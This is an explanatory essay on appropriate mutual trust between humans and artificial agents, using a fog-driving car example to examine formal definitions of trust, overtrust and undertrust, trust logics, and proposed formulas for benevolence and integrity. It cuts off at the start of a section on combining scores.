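# Appropriate mutual trust in human-agent teams: when trust matches trustworthiness

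## What it means for trust to match trustworthiness

A team of humans and artificial agents has appropriate mutual trust when each member trusts every other member exactly as much as that member is trustworthy. The agents may be robots or software, as long as they act with some independence and share a task with people. Examples include a robot that searches rubble for survivors alongside a rescue crew and a system that guides a driver. Researchers who study human teams have long considered mutual trust one of the things that make teamwork effective. But a team whose members trust each other a great deal can still do badly if they trust members who cannot do the work.

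In *Trust should correspond to Trustworthiness*, Centeio Jorge, Mehrotra and colleagues (2021) set out to define appropriate trust formally. They treat trust as a belief that the trustor (the one who trusts) holds about how trustworthy the trustee (the one being trusted) is for some task. Trust is appropriate when that belief corresponds to the trustee's actual trustworthiness. Either role can be filled by a human or an artificial agent. They admit that the idea sounds obvious, but it gets harder when one asks what a machine would have to believe about a person. They use the example of a car to show why a machine would need such beliefs.

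### A car with two drivers

The car has two modes, an idea taken from Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's work on human control over machines. By default, a human drives and follows an artificial agent's instructions. When the agent recognises a dangerous situation, it takes over. The human and the agent share the goal of bringing the human to the destination safely and pleasantly while respecting society's ethical norms.

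Say the car is on a motorway in fog, and the agent tells the driver not to change lanes because another car is coming up alongside. The driver has to judge whether the agent's instructions are good. The agent has to estimate whether the driver will obey, because it must take the wheel if the driver won't. Centeio Jorge and colleagues concede that it may seem counter-intuitive for the agent to judge the driver, but without that estimate the agent could react only to the danger itself. It would either interrupt drivers who were already responding safely or wait too long to take over from those who weren't.

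Trust can go wrong in both directions. The driver overtrusts the agent when they believe it is more trustworthy than it is. Suppose the fog has degraded the agent's sensors, the display shows a clear lane, and the driver pulls out without looking and causes a collision. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, describe real cases of overtrust. Pilots who trusted an autopilot failed to take manual control while it crashed their Airbus A320. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when its automated navigation system malfunctioned, so the ship drifted off course and ran aground.

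Undertrust is the opposite error, in which trust falls below trustworthiness. A driver who undertrusts the agent ignores a sound warning and changes lanes, or switches the system off. The result may again be an accident, or only a lost benefit, as in the paper mills where, according to Lee and See, some operators rejected automated controllers. People can undertrust automation even when it performs as well as they do. Lee and See also describe a study by Liu, Fuld and Wickens in which people had more confidence in their own ability than in automation that drew on their own behaviour and performed exactly as well.

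The agent can make the same two mistakes about the driver. If it overtrusts a tired driver who has not looked at the panel for a minute, it keeps issuing instructions, expecting them to work, and takes over only after the gap has closed. If it undertrusts a driver who has seen the danger and is already braking, it takes over anyway. Nobody need get hurt, but she loses control of her car for no reason, and after a few such episodes she may well switch the system off. In *Modelling Artificial Trust for Effective Human-AI Teamwork*, a dissertation that develops the 2021 account, Centeio Jorge (2026) defends the proposition that the agent's trust in the human affects the human's trust in the agent. If that is right, an error in the agent's trust can lead to an error in the driver's.

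The most dangerous combination is probably overtrust on both sides. For example, a driver may expect the car's agent to take over in time while the agent predicts that the driver will brake, so neither acts. This team would score high on a measure that captured only the amount of mutual trust.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

People use "trustworthiness", "trust" and "reliance" interchangeably in everyday speech. Trustworthiness is a property of the trustee, the extent to which they can and will do the task as the trustor needs it done. It varies with the task and the conditions, so someone who can be trusted to drive a car may be unable to fly a plane. In the formal account, trust is the trustor's belief about the trustee's trustworthiness. Reliance is the act of depending on the trustee.

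Trust, trustworthiness and reliance can each occur without the other two. A skilled, attentive driver who would follow every sensible instruction may be new to the car. The agent starts with a low estimate of her and does all the driving itself, so it neither trusts her nor relies on her, although she is trustworthy. Another driver wrongly trusts an agent whose maps are years out of date. When a lorry brakes in front of him, he swerves before he can consult the display, so he has not relied on the agent. Lee and See describe operators in a similar position, who trust the automation and intend to use it but do not have time to engage it. Reliance on its own is perhaps the least expected case. In thick fog, a driver who can see nothing through the windscreen may follow the agent's advice because there is nothing else to go on, while rightly thinking the advice poor.

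Experiments support the distinction. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) describes a 1994 study by Bauhs and Cooke in which information about an expert system helped users calibrate their confidence in its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. Reliance also depends on self-confidence. Lee and See report that operators who are sure of themselves and have little trust in the system tend to use manual control, while operators with little confidence in themselves are more inclined to leave the work to the automatic controller.

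Behaviour that looks like overtrust can have another explanation. In studies that Lee and See review, people doing several tasks at once missed failures of highly reliable automation, whereas people whose only task was to watch it caught almost all of them. The busy operators may have trusted the automation too much. Another explanation, which Lee and See take from Moray, is that they checked about as often as made sense, given the effort checking takes and how seldom the automation fails. Their behaviour would be the same in either case, so we cannot tell just from a log of instructions that the driver obeyed whether the driver trusted the agent, let alone whether he or she was right to.

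Lee and See distinguish trust from reliance using a scheme from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. They treat trust as an attitude that grows out of beliefs about the machine, and reliance as a behaviour. Centeio Jorge and colleagues instead treat trust as the belief itself.

### Trust that a machine can hold

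Natural trust is trust held by a human, and artificial trust is trust held by an artificial agent. Centeio Jorge credits Azevedo-Sá and colleagues with introducing the second term in 2021, and stresses that artificial trust is inspired by natural trust but differs from it. She also separates it from computational trust, which covers any formal model of trust implemented as an algorithm. For example, a program that simulates how a driver comes to trust a car is a computational model of natural trust, while the car's own estimate of how far it can trust the driver is artificial trust.

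Centeio Jorge and colleagues use the word "belief" as it is used in the Belief-Desire-Intention architecture, a standard design for software agents. Such a program stores beliefs about the world, goals, and plans it has committed to. Any notion of the world that the program can change counts as a belief. In the car, it might be a number, say 0.8 for how likely this driver is to obey a lane instruction in fog. If the driver ignores two instructions, the program might lower the number to 0.6. It could adjust an estimate of driving skill in the same way, using the driver's speed, braking and distance from other vehicles, or outside reports such as an accident record. The agent need not feel anything about the driver. Centeio Jorge wants the number to be explicit, rather than implicit in a model's internal parameters as in some systems, so that people can see how the agent computes its trust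 and challenge the result.

The agent's decision to rely on the driver depends on the situation as well as on its estimate of the driver's trustworthiness. An estimate of 0.6 may be enough to leave the driver in control on an empty road but too low beside a lorry. Centeio Jorge notes that a lower estimate may suffice for the agent to act on its trust in urgent situations, and that not trusting is sometimes riskier than trusting. The agent can therefore rely on the driver at one moment and take over at the next, even if the driver's trustworthiness hasn't changed and the agent's belief about it is accurate.

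Centeio Jorge reports that some researchers think no one can truly model trust, and would have developers speak of expectation or reliability instead. The formal account depends little on the word, since one can still ask whether an expectation fits the driver. She also reports a more serious worry. People are highly sensitive to how others perceive their trustworthiness, and they have good reason to fear losing a job or being refused a loan because they are labeled "untrustworthy". Changing the term doesn't help someone who has been wrongly labeled. If anything, the worry is a reason to insist that artificial trust be appropriate, because a driver whom the agent underrates has grounds for complaint whether or not the error also harms the team.

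### How appropriate trust became the aim

For most of this question's history, researchers considered only humans' trust in machines. Mehrotra and colleagues begin their account with the computer-based decision aids of the early 1980s, whose users tended to accept advice even when it was clearly wrong. In 1987 Muir presented a model of how trust between humans and machines changes, intended to help calibrate users' trust in such aids, or bring it to the right level. Ten years later Parasuraman and Riley classified the ways people use automation badly. They called overreliance "misuse" and the failure to use what the automation can do "disuse". Overtrust may lead to misuse and undertrust to disuse, though neither has to, for the reasons already given.

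The most cited definition of trust comes from the study of organisations. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as "the willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of ...", based on the expectation that the other party will do something important to the trustor, whether or not the trustor can monitor or control them. This definition suits the driver in the fog, who cannot check the neighbouring lane and has to act on the agent's word. It also separates trust from reliance. In later work, Mayer and Davis distinguish trust from its outcomes, which are various kinds of risk-taking in the relationship.

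Centeio Jorge and colleagues quote this definition, but their own account does not quite follow it. Willingness is closer to an intention than to a belief. Two drivers with the same opinion of the agent may differ in how willing they are to depend on it, because one of them has a child in the back seat. Willingness can be rash or timid, but it cannot be true or false, so it makes sense to ask whether trust corresponds to anything only because the formal account treats trust as a belief. Treating trust this way leaves open how much risk a trustor should accept at a given level of trust. Centeio Jorge and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that many other models include risk, utility and motivation alongside trustworthiness.

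In 2004 Lee and See responded to the concern with misuse and disuse by advising designers to "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust." They also described how trust can fail to match what the automation can do, either in its level or in how it responds to change. The advice was needed because, according to a review by Mehrotra and colleagues, research on calibrating trust had developed more slowly than research on promoting it. Interest in appropriate trust grew sharply between 2012 and 2022, but researchers did not agree on a definition, and Mehrotra and colleagues still find confusion between appropriate trust and appropriate reliance.

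By 2021, there was research on how humans trust each other and how artificial agents trust each other, and a good deal on how humans trust machines. In their paper that year, Centeio Jorge and colleagues reported finding little on how an artificial agent should trust a human. They considered the existing work preliminary, including methods for detecting from social cues or memories of past episodes whether a person is being trustworthy. They also said that no one had formally defined appropriate mutual trust for human-agent teams. Logics of trust for artificial agents already existed, as did the idea of matching trust to capability, so the paper's contribution was an attempt to express trust in both directions in one notation, together with the agent's beliefs about how much the human trusts it. Centeio Jorge wrote in 2026 that there were still no computational models of human trustworthiness,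 with its several dimensions, that predict how people will perform on different tasks when they work with an agent.

A definition alone is not enough to judge whether trust in a particular car is appropriate. The 2021 paper explicitly leaves aside how the beliefs arise and how to evaluate them, and it does not test its own expressions. An evaluator therefore first has to write down who trusts whom, and for which task. The next step is to choose the qualities on which trustworthiness for that task depends, because an estimate of the wrong quality can be accurate and still useless. The evaluator can then state what must hold at once for the driver's trust in the agent and the agent's trust in the driver, and decide how close a belief must come to the facts to count as a match. Measurement comes after these steps. It starts with the agent's trustworthiness and the driver's trust in it, because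 the driver's trustworthiness and the agent's estimate of it are harder to measure. If trust and trustworthiness differ, one of them has to change, and a further test is needed to show that the change has brought them closer together.

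## Writing trust down as a belief about trustworthiness

In 2021, Centeio Jorge and colleagues built their statement of who trusts whom in two steps, and a 2024 chapter by a larger group extended it. Each step adds something that trustworthiness depends on.

### From two names to a context

The simplest version has only a trustor x and a trustee y:

T(x, y) = B_x(TW_y)

T(x, y) is x's trust in y, TW_y is y's trustworthiness, and B_x(...) is what x believes about whatever is in the brackets. If h is the human and a is the agent, T(h, a) is the driver's trust in the car's agent and T(a, h) is the agent's trust in the driver, and neither follows from the other.

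Written as TW_y, trustworthiness is something that y has to the same degree towards everyone. That is roughly right for skill, since a driver steers equally well whichever agent is advising her. But Mayer, Davis and Schoorman also count benevolence and integrity as parts of trustworthiness. Benevolence is goodwill towards a particular trustor, and integrity means holding to principles that this trustor finds acceptable. A driver may also follow the instructions of an agent she thinks intelligent and ignore those of another. Centeio Jorge and colleagues therefore add the trustor to the trustee's side:

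T(x, y) = B_x(TW_y(x))

The letter x now appears twice on the right. In B_x it shows whose belief it is, and in TW_y(x) it shows towards whom y is trustworthy. An insurer could hold a belief about TW_h(a), how trustworthy the driver is towards the car's agent, without itself having to trust the driver. Trustworthiness towards x is still a fact about x and y, not x's opinion. For example, the agent can be wrong about whether this driver follows its instructions.

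The task is still missing. Centeio Jorge, van Zoelen and colleagues (2024), in *Appropriate context-dependent artificial trust in human-machine teamwork*, include it together with the make-up of the team:

T(x, y, τ, E) = B_x(TW_{y,τ,E}(x))

Here τ (tau) is the task and E is the team configuration. Suppose the agent believes that the driver can drive a car and pilot a plane, but she has never piloted one. Without τ, we would have to call its trust in her both appropriate and inappropriate. Specifying τ separates the two beliefs, so we can say that the agent is right about her driving but overtrusts her to fly.

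Team configuration includes how long the team will exist, who belongs to it, what its members know in common, who supervises whom and how they communicate. The 2024 chapter does not vary E in its car example, but its other examples suggest why E might matter. Rescuers in a disaster may work beside strangers who came as reinforcements, whereas workers on an assembly line see the same colleagues for months. In the car, E would change if a driving instructor took the passenger seat. A learner might obey the agent only while the instructor was watching, so her trustworthiness would change even though x, y and τ stayed the same. Centeio Jorge and colleagues offer their list of features as suggestions and call for systematic experiments, so we don't yet know which features matter.

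The fog has no obvious place in the 2024 version. In 2021 the group included a symbol for the environment when they wrote trustworthiness as a weighted sum of qualities, but the later chapter replaces it with team configuration. An evaluator who uses the later form should probably put the conditions into the task and write "hold the lane in thick fog" rather than "hold the lane". But a task can be too specific. Holding this lane at 8:14 this morning will happen only once, so no record of similar cases can show how trustworthy the driver is at it.

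### What the symbols leave open

A belief can be all or nothing, or it can come in degrees, and Centeio Jorge and colleagues do not say which they mean by B_x. People ordinarily believe statements that are either true or false, such as that the driver will hold her lane. TW_y looks like a quantity, not a statement, in which case B_x(TW_y) has to be the value that x assigns to it. When Centeio Jorge and colleagues discuss overtrust and undertrust, they use "greater than" and "less than" signs to compare beliefs, which makes sense only if beliefs come in degrees. They also admit that the right level of belief is hard to formalise and measure.

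Even a numerical trust value can mean several things. If the agent's trust in the driver is 0.8, it may be 80 per cent sure that she will obey the instruction now on the display, expect her to obey four out of every five instructions, or rate her skill at 0.8 on a scale where 1 is perfect. An evaluator can compare the expected rate with her actual rate. The 80 per cent certainty cannot match the outcome in the same way, because she will either obey this instruction or not.

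The number also doesn't show how much evidence supports it. An agent might arrive at 0.8 after one trip or after 500, and it should give up the estimate much more readily after only one. In *A non-reductionist Approach to Trust*, Castelfranchi, Falcone and Lorini distinguish plausible belief from certain belief, but B_x does not.

Trustworthiness is also ambiguous. Centeio Jorge and colleagues call it an "objective property of the trustee", but they also describe it as how the trustee will actually perform the action. These definitions can give different answers when luck affects the outcome. Suppose a driver stays in her lane 99 times out of 100, but this time she sneezes and drifts over the line. The agent that trusted her was right but unlucky if trustworthiness is a lasting disposition, whereas it overtrusted her if trustworthiness is what she actually does. The second definition also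 counts a reckless driver as trustworthy on a morning when she happens to stay in her lane.

The disposition is the better choice because the agent has to decide before it knows what the driver will do, and it should get no credit for a lucky guess. In their car example, Centeio Jorge and colleagues also describe the agent's trust as what it believes the human will do if the agent gives a certain instruction. That conditional description fits a disposition better than a single event. But no one can observe a disposition directly. An evaluator has to infer it from a run of similar cases, which is another reason not to define the task too narrowly.

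### Is trust a belief at all?

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman treat trust as a willingness rather than a belief. In their model, one cause of trust is the trustor's perception of the trustee's trustworthiness, and another is the trustor's propensity to trust, a general tendency to trust others whatever the situation. Centeio Jorge and colleagues therefore use "trust" for what Mayer and colleagues would call perceived trustworthiness.

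Propensity may well work through belief on the first day, when a trusting person assumes that a new agent is good until it makes a mistake. But after a hundred trips, a driver who knows exactly how good the agent is may still hate to give up the wheel. She does not undertrust the agent by the formula's definition, so an evaluator should record her belief and her willingness separately. Centeio Jorge and colleagues come close to conceding this distinction when they call trust an attitude that "involves" perceived trustworthiness, shortly before they equate it with a belief.

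Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone, whose theory of trust underlies much of the work on software agents, object to reducing trust to a probability. In *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability* (2000), they argue that this view, which they associate with economics and game theory, is merely quantitative and opaque. They describe trust as a complex structure of beliefs and goals that requires the trustor to have some theory of the trustee's mind.

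Suppose an agent puts the chance that the driver will hold her lane at 0.6. If the trouble is that she lacks the skill, the agent should take over. If she doubts the agent and is tempted to ignore it, the agent should explain its instruction. If the road is icy, it should slow the car. The probability could be 0.6 in all three cases, so the agent can't choose a response from that number alone. Herzig, Lorini and colleagues report in *Prolegomena for a logic of trust and reputation* that, for this kind of reason, Castelfranchi and Falcone separate what the trustor attributes to the trustee from what it attributes to the surroundings.

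This is a strong argument against a single probability, but a weaker one against B_x(TW_y(x)), because trustworthiness can have several parts and x can have a belief about each. The formula's main omission is the trustor's goal. For Castelfranchi and Falcone, a trustor trusts someone to do something only if it bears on what the trustor wants, and is otherwise just predicting. The omission matters little in a team whose members share a goal. It would matter if the driver wanted to take the scenic route and the agent wanted to arrive on time, because each could then predict the other accurately without being able to rely on the other.

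Many philosophers would say that trust takes more than a belief plus a goal. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Annette Baier distinguished trusting someone, which means counting on their goodwill, from merely relying on their habits. Kant's neighbours, for example, could tell the time by his regular habits. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them. Mark Ryan drew a similar distinction in *In AI We Trust* (2020). He argued that people can rely on AI but cannot trust it, because it has no emotions and no one can hold it responsible for what it does.

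Castelfranchi and Falcone reject the restriction to persons. In *Principles of Trust for MAS. Cognitive Anatomy, Social Importance, and Quantification* (1998), they treat reliance on objects and tools as the most basic form of non-social trust, and in a later handbook chapter, *Trust*, they maintain that people can trust instruments and technologies. This is partly a disagreement about the word "trust". A more substantial reply is that there are people behind the machine. In *A minimal logic of trust*, Herzig's examples of trustees include the designers of an algorithm and the platforms that use it, as well as the algorithm itself. But if a driver trusts the manufacturer, y in the formula should be the manufacturer, not the machine.

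The formal account can also accommodate Ryan's objection to calling this trust, by treating it as a claim about how trustworthy machines are. If the agent has no goodwill, a driver who believes that it cares about her overtrusts it in that respect, however well it perceives the road. Ryan's argument doesn't apply when the agent is the trustor, because the driver has motives and can answer for what she does. Baier's distinction might still rule out calling the agent's estimate trust, since it is doubtful that anyone can betray a car, but the estimate itself would not change.

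### Two logics that say more

Castelfranchi and Falcone stated their definition of trust informally, and several groups have since put it into formal logic. Herzig, Lorini, Hübner and Vercouter did so in *A logic of trust and reputation*, published in 2010. Two related papers set out the central definition, which has a trustor i, a trustee j, an action α (alpha) and a goal φ (phi). In the version by Hübner, Lorini and colleagues, in *From cognitive trust theories to computational trust*, and with B_i for what i believes, it comes to:

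OccTrust(i, j, α, φ) = Goal_i(φ) ∧ B_i(Able_j(α)) ∧ B_i(Achieves_j(α, φ)) ∧ B_i(Intends_j(α))

The sign ∧ means "and", so i trusts j to do α in order to achieve φ if i has the goal φ and believes that j is able to do α, that doing α will bring about φ, and that j intends to do α. In the fog, the agent trusts the driver if it wants to avoid a collision and believes that she can hold her lane, that doing so will prevent a collision, and that she intends to hold it.

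"Occ" stands for occurrent, meaning that the trust is about an action here and now. In this logic, an agent is about to do something exactly when it is able to do it and intends to, so occurrent trust amounts to a belief that the trustee is going to achieve the goal by acting. Herzig and colleagues also define dispositional trust, for a goal that the trustor might have one day. The trustor then believes that from now on, whenever certain conditions hold, the trustee will be able and willing to act and the action will work. In their example, a seller will send a product if the buyer has paid, the seller is not ill, and the postal service is not on strike. Occurrent trust follows from dispositional trust under some conditions, but the reverse does not hold. An evaluator can use these two definitions to state which reading of trustworthiness a claim depends on, which the 2021 notation does not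 specify.

The logic also gives mistaken trust an exact meaning. An agent's beliefs must be consistent but can be false. If the car's agent wrongly believes that the driver intends to stay in her lane, it overtrusts her, and its error is about her intention rather than her ability.

Undertrust can also take more than one form. Herzig distinguishes mistrust, which is lacking the belief that the trustee can and will do what is needed, from distrust, which is believing that the trustee could do it but will not. A driver on her first day with the car may mistrust a good agent because she knows nothing about it, so she needs information. A driver who distrusts the same agent needs a reason to change her mind. In Herzig's simpler logic, leaving something unchanged can also be an action, which suits an instruction not to change lanes.

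The beliefs described so far are either held or not held. A later extension allows for degrees by using a belief operator with a strength between 0 and 1. Hübner and colleagues built a program on this basis and tried it in a simulated market where competing agents appraise paintings and ask one another for opinions. Their agent measured how strongly it believed a partner would answer by the share of past requests the partner had answered, and held the belief only if that share was above 0.9. It also estimated how good each partner's appraisals were for paintings of a given era. They report that the agent did well against its competitors and that every property in the definition proved useful. The experiment is evidence that a machine can hold this kind of trust in other software, but no people took part, so it is not evidence that a machine can judge a driver.

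Huang, Kwiatkowska and Olejnik (2019), in *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems*, start from the same theory but make probability basic. They model agents as players in a game in which chance helps to determine what happens next. An ordinary statement in the logic they extend has the form P^{≥0.9}ψ, meaning that the task ψ (psi) will succeed with a probability of at least 0.9. To this they add each agent's beliefs, goals and intentions, and they define separate kinds of trust. A has competence trust in B when A believes that B is able to do ψ, and disposition trust when A believes that B is willing to do it. Each is a matter of degree, which they describe as an expectation weighted by belief. In simplified form, one can write it as

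trust of A in B for ψ = Σ_s b_A(s) · p_B(ψ, s)

For each state s that B might be in, one multiplies the probability A assigns to that state by the probability that B does ψ in it, then adds the results.

Their example is a game between Alice, who has 10 dollars, and Bob, who has 5. If Alice invests her money with Bob, he can turn the 15 dollars into 40. He then either shares, which leaves each of them with 20, or keeps everything. Alice is certain that Bob is able to share, so her competence trust is 1. Suppose she thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that he always shares and a 40 per cent chance that he never does. Her disposition trust is then 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. Investing gives her 12 dollars on average, against the 10 she already has. If her disposition trust were 0.4, investing would give her only 8 on average, and she would do better to keep her money. The stakes affect her decision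 but not her belief about Bob. Her 0.6 may also be a sensible estimate even though Bob himself either always shares or never does.

The two logics can give different numbers for the same beliefs. Suppose the car's agent believes with strength 0.9 that the driver will hold her lane, and with strength 0.7 that holding it will avoid a collision. Hübner and colleagues take the smaller number, so the agent's trust has strength 0.7. If the two strengths are treated as probabilities of independent conditions, the chance that both hold is 0.63. With ten such conditions at 0.9 each, the smallest number is still 0.9, but the joint probability is only about 0.35. An evaluator who hears that an agent trusts someone "to degree 0.9" therefore needs to know how the agent combined its beliefs before comparing the figure with anything else.

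Huang and colleagues use a more expressive logic, in which beliefs depend on the whole history of events, because trust changes with experience. They prove that, as a result, no algorithm can decide in every case whether a statement in the full logic is true of a given system, but they identify restricted versions for which an algorithm can. A designer who wanted a guarantee that the car's agent will never come to trust a driver too little would have to use one of these restricted versions.

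### When perception becomes part of trustworthiness

The discussion so far has separated the trustee's trustworthiness from the trustor's belief about it. In *A Formal Account of AI Trustworthiness*, Bisconti, Aquilino and colleagues make the observer's perception part of trustworthiness itself. They start from an international standard that defines trustworthiness as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way. They prefer to call it an attribute, which an observer assigns to a system when it behaves as the observer expects. In their example, a robot pours water into a glass. If it moves awkwardly, people will doubt that it can do the job, whatever its mechanical abilities.

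Their formula for overall trustworthiness is

T = 1 / (1 + |Ti − Tp|)

Here T stands for trustworthiness, not trust as before. Ti is intrinsic trustworthiness, the share of the qualities needed for the task that the system actually has. Tp is perceived trustworthiness, which depends on how the behaviour people observe compares with what they expect. The vertical bars mean only the size of the difference counts. If a car's agent has an intrinsic score of 0.9 and the driver perceives 0.4, the difference is 0.5 and T is about 0.67. If she perceives 0.9, T is 1.

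But T is also 1 when both scores are zero. By this measure, a useless agent that everyone knows is useless is perfectly trustworthy, and more trustworthy than an excellent agent that people underrate. People asking whether to let the agent drive can't mean this by "trustworthy".

It also makes T unusable as the standard for trust. T depends partly on the observer's own perception, so a mismatch between the two doesn't show that she is wrong. The driver who perceives 0.9 in an agent whose intrinsic score is 0.9 has made no mistake, yet her perception differs from T, which is 1. The driver who perceives 0.4 is 0.5 below the intrinsic score but only about 0.27 below T, because her low perception has lowered T.

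The formula makes more sense as a measure of how well trust matches trustworthiness. Intrinsic trustworthiness then corresponds to TW_y(x), perceived trustworthiness to x's trust, and T to how appropriate that trust is. The measure is still rough, because it gives the same result for overtrust and undertrust of the same size, and it never falls below one half if both scores run from 0 to 1.

Bisconti and colleagues list many limits of their work. The formula covers one system and one observer at one moment, the necessary qualities vary with the use, and the researchers have not yet tested their claims about perception in experiments. They also concede that the line between intrinsic and perceived qualities is disputable, because the "intrinsic" ones are those a developer has chosen to build in. But that choice does not make the qualities depend on perception. A developer may decide that a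 car's agent should detect vehicles alongside at 50 metres in fog, and a test can show whether it does without asking the driver.

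## Choosing the qualities that make a teammate trustworthy

Trustworthiness is a single term in the formula T(x, y) = B_x(TW_y(x)), but to estimate it for a particular task, an evaluator has to know which qualities it consists of. Good eyesight, for example, helps a driver stay in her lane in fog, but it won't make her stop to help at an accident. Researchers have drawn up three well-known lists of qualities, each for a different kind of trustor and trustee.

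### Three lists for three kinds of relationship

In their work on trust between people in organisations, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman list ability, benevolence and integrity as the qualities that make someone trustworthy. They define ability as the skills, competencies and characteristics that give someone influence in a particular domain. Their definition of benevolence excludes self-interest, so a driver who is considerate only because her insurer pays her for it would not count as benevolent.

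Castelfranchi and Falcone, writing with software agents in mind, say a trustor must believe that the trustee is competent, meaning it can produce the expected result, and willing, meaning it will do the task. For people who use automation, Lee and See list performance (what the automation does), process (how it works), and purpose (why its designers built it).

Centeio Jorge compares the lists by the question that each quality helps to answer:

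| List | Trustor | Trustee | Can they do it? | Will they do it? | How will they do it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayer and colleagues | Human | Human | Ability | Benevolence | Integrity |
| Castelfranchi and Falcone | Software agent | Software agent | Competence | Willingness | – |
| Lee and See | Human | Machine | Performance | Purpose | Process |

The columns match only loosely. Purpose, for example, belongs to the designers more than to the machine. A driver who takes a system designed for motorways into a town centre may get poor results even though the system is not refusing to do anything.

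For the driver's trust in the car's agent, an evaluator can start from Lee and See's list. Centeio Jorge and colleagues caution, however, that this list describes how people perceive technology, and that using it to model trustworthiness itself would need further study. None of these lists was made for a machine that has to judge a person, so for the agent's trust in the driver, the evaluator has to borrow a list from another kind of relationship.

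In 2021, Centeio Jorge and colleagues applied Mayer's model of trustworthiness both to people's trust in agents and to agents' trust in people. They thought earlier research on appropriate trust had concentrated on the machine's ability and neglected its benevolence and integrity. In one of their examples, a car's agent detects an accident, stops, calls the emergency services and asks the driver to check on the victims. A driver who prioritizes helping others may trust the agent more for this, even though stopping to help isn't evidence of how well the agent changes lanes.

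### Hidden qualities and visible signs

The agent can't observe a driver's skill or goodwill directly. Bacharach and Gambetta call such hidden qualities krypta, and the observable signs of them manifesta. Centeio Jorge gives the example of a colleague who is always punctual. We may infer that he is committed, and trust him with tasks where punctuality matters.

Centeio Jorge, Tielman and Jonker (2022), in *Assessing artificial trust in human-agent teams*, suggest signs of each of Mayer's qualities. An agent could judge ability by how long a person takes to do a task, or the score they achieve, and by how well they use their tools. To judge benevolence, it could look at whether the person volunteers help that does not serve their own goals and, in a team with several agents, whether they favour one of them. To judge integrity, it could count how often the person gives up on tasks they have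 accepted and how often their actions differ from what they said, and check whether they lie to one agent more than to the others.

One sign can point to several qualities. A driver who abandons a manoeuvre she had agreed to may take her promises lightly, or she may have found the manoeuvre too hard. Someone who helps one agent more than another may like that agent better, or its tasks may be easier. Centeio Jorge notes that researchers sometimes count commitment and availability as benevolence and sometimes as integrity. Two agents that watch the same driver can therefore reach different conclusions about her if their designers sorted the signs differently.

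### A score for each quality

The 2021 paper includes several suggestions for turning evidence into numbers. For ability, Centeio Jorge and colleagues would rely on existing programs that combine task success, errors, skills and knowledge. They had much less to build on for benevolence. Urbano, Rocha and Oliveira had complained that researchers evaluated most computational models of trust on simple, unchanging populations of agents, and left out the social side of trust. Centeio Jorge and colleagues adopted a formula for benevolence from Urbano's group, the only such model they could find, although *The Impact of Competence and Benevolence in a Computational Model of Trust* (2018) had also appeared by then. The formula, their expression 9, is:

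ben_{x,y} = ½ ρ + ½ (V / n)

Here ben_{x,y} is the benevolence of trustee y towards trustor x, and V is the total value of the agreements the two have made so far. Centeio Jorge and colleagues do not define n, but it is presumably the number of agreements. The "coefficient of benevolent actions", ρ (rho), runs from 0 to 1. It is the correlation between the number of agreements and their running total value, and is meant to capture the trend in how the trustee has treated the trustor.

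The paper has no worked examples, so the numbers from here on are illustrative. Suppose the driver agrees to four requests from the car's agent and keeps all but the third agreement. Each kept agreement scores 1 and each broken one 0, so the running total is 1, 2, 2, 3, which has a correlation of 0.95 with the count 1, 2, 3, 4. The average score is 0.75, so her benevolence is half of 0.95 plus half of 0.75, or 0.85.

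The formula needs at least two past interactions, because correlation is undefined for a single point. Even with more, it can give strange results. If the driver keeps only the last of the four agreements, the running total is 0, 0, 0, 1. The correlation is still 0.77, and her benevolence is 0.51. If she keeps only the first, the total stays at 1 throughout, and the correlation is undefined. Keeping one agreement in four can therefore lead to a middling score or no score, depending on which agreement was kept. This happens because a running total cannot fall unless agreements can have negative values, so a poor record can still produce a strong upward trend.

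The formula also probably does not measure goodwill, since a driver may keep every agreement only out of fear of a fine. Centeio Jorge and colleagues suspect that benevolence may not develop between people and agents as it does between people. Mayer and colleagues proposed that integrity matters most early in a relationship, before meaningful benevolence has had time to develop. Partly for this reason, the 2021 group gave integrity more attention.

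They define integrity as the similarity between the human's and the agent's values, and in particular between the priorities they give to those values. In slightly simplified notation, expression 10 is:

if Sim_a(B_a(priority_h(V_h)), priority_a(V_a)) ↑ then B_a(I_h(a)) ↑

V_h and V_a are now the values of the human and the agent, and Sim_a is how similar the agent believes the two rankings to be. The more similar they seem, the higher the agent's belief in the human's integrity, I_h(a). Expression 11 is the same rule with both arrows pointing down. (The original has I_a(h) in place of I_h(a), which would ordinarily mean the agent's integrity towards the human, but the accompanying text is about the human's.)

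These rules give a direction but no number. Kendall's rank correlation can provide one by comparing the rankings pair by pair. Suppose the agent ranks safety first, then punctuality, comfort and scenery, and the driver agrees except that she prefers scenery to comfort. The rankings agree on five of the six pairs of values and disagree on one, so the correlation is (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67. Another common measure, Spearman's, gives 0.8 for the same rankings, so an evaluator has to report the method along with the score.

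A second driver shares the agent's ranking except that he puts punctuality above safety. He also scores 0.67, although most people would be far more worried about him. Both measures treat a swap at the top of the ranking the same as a swap at the bottom, so a designer who cares about safety needs a measure that gives more weight to the top.

Having similar values also differs from having integrity, which Mayer and colleagues define as adhering to principles the trustor finds acceptable. A driver can sincerely rank safety first and still read messages at the wheel. A trustor can also accept principles that differ from its own, as a passenger may accept a driver who is more cautious than she is.

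If the agent knows nothing about a person's values, Centeio Jorge and colleagues would have it ask other agents. Expression 12 adds up the beliefs that the others communicate about the person's integrity, and expression 13 divides the sum by their number:

IR_a(a₀) = CB_a / n

CB_a is the sum of the communicated beliefs, and IR_a(a₀) is the integrity reputation of teammate a₀. If three agents report 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, the sum is 2.1 and the reputation is 2.1/3 = 0.7.

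The average hides disagreement, and the agent that reported 0.4 may be the only one that has seen the driver under pressure. Combining the two ideas about integrity creates a more serious problem. If integrity means similarity of values, each agent has judged the driver by its own values. A delivery van's agent that puts speed first might report 0.9 for a driver who does the same. A car's agent that puts safety first would then treat that score as a reason to trust the driver, when it should be a warning.

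### Combining the scores

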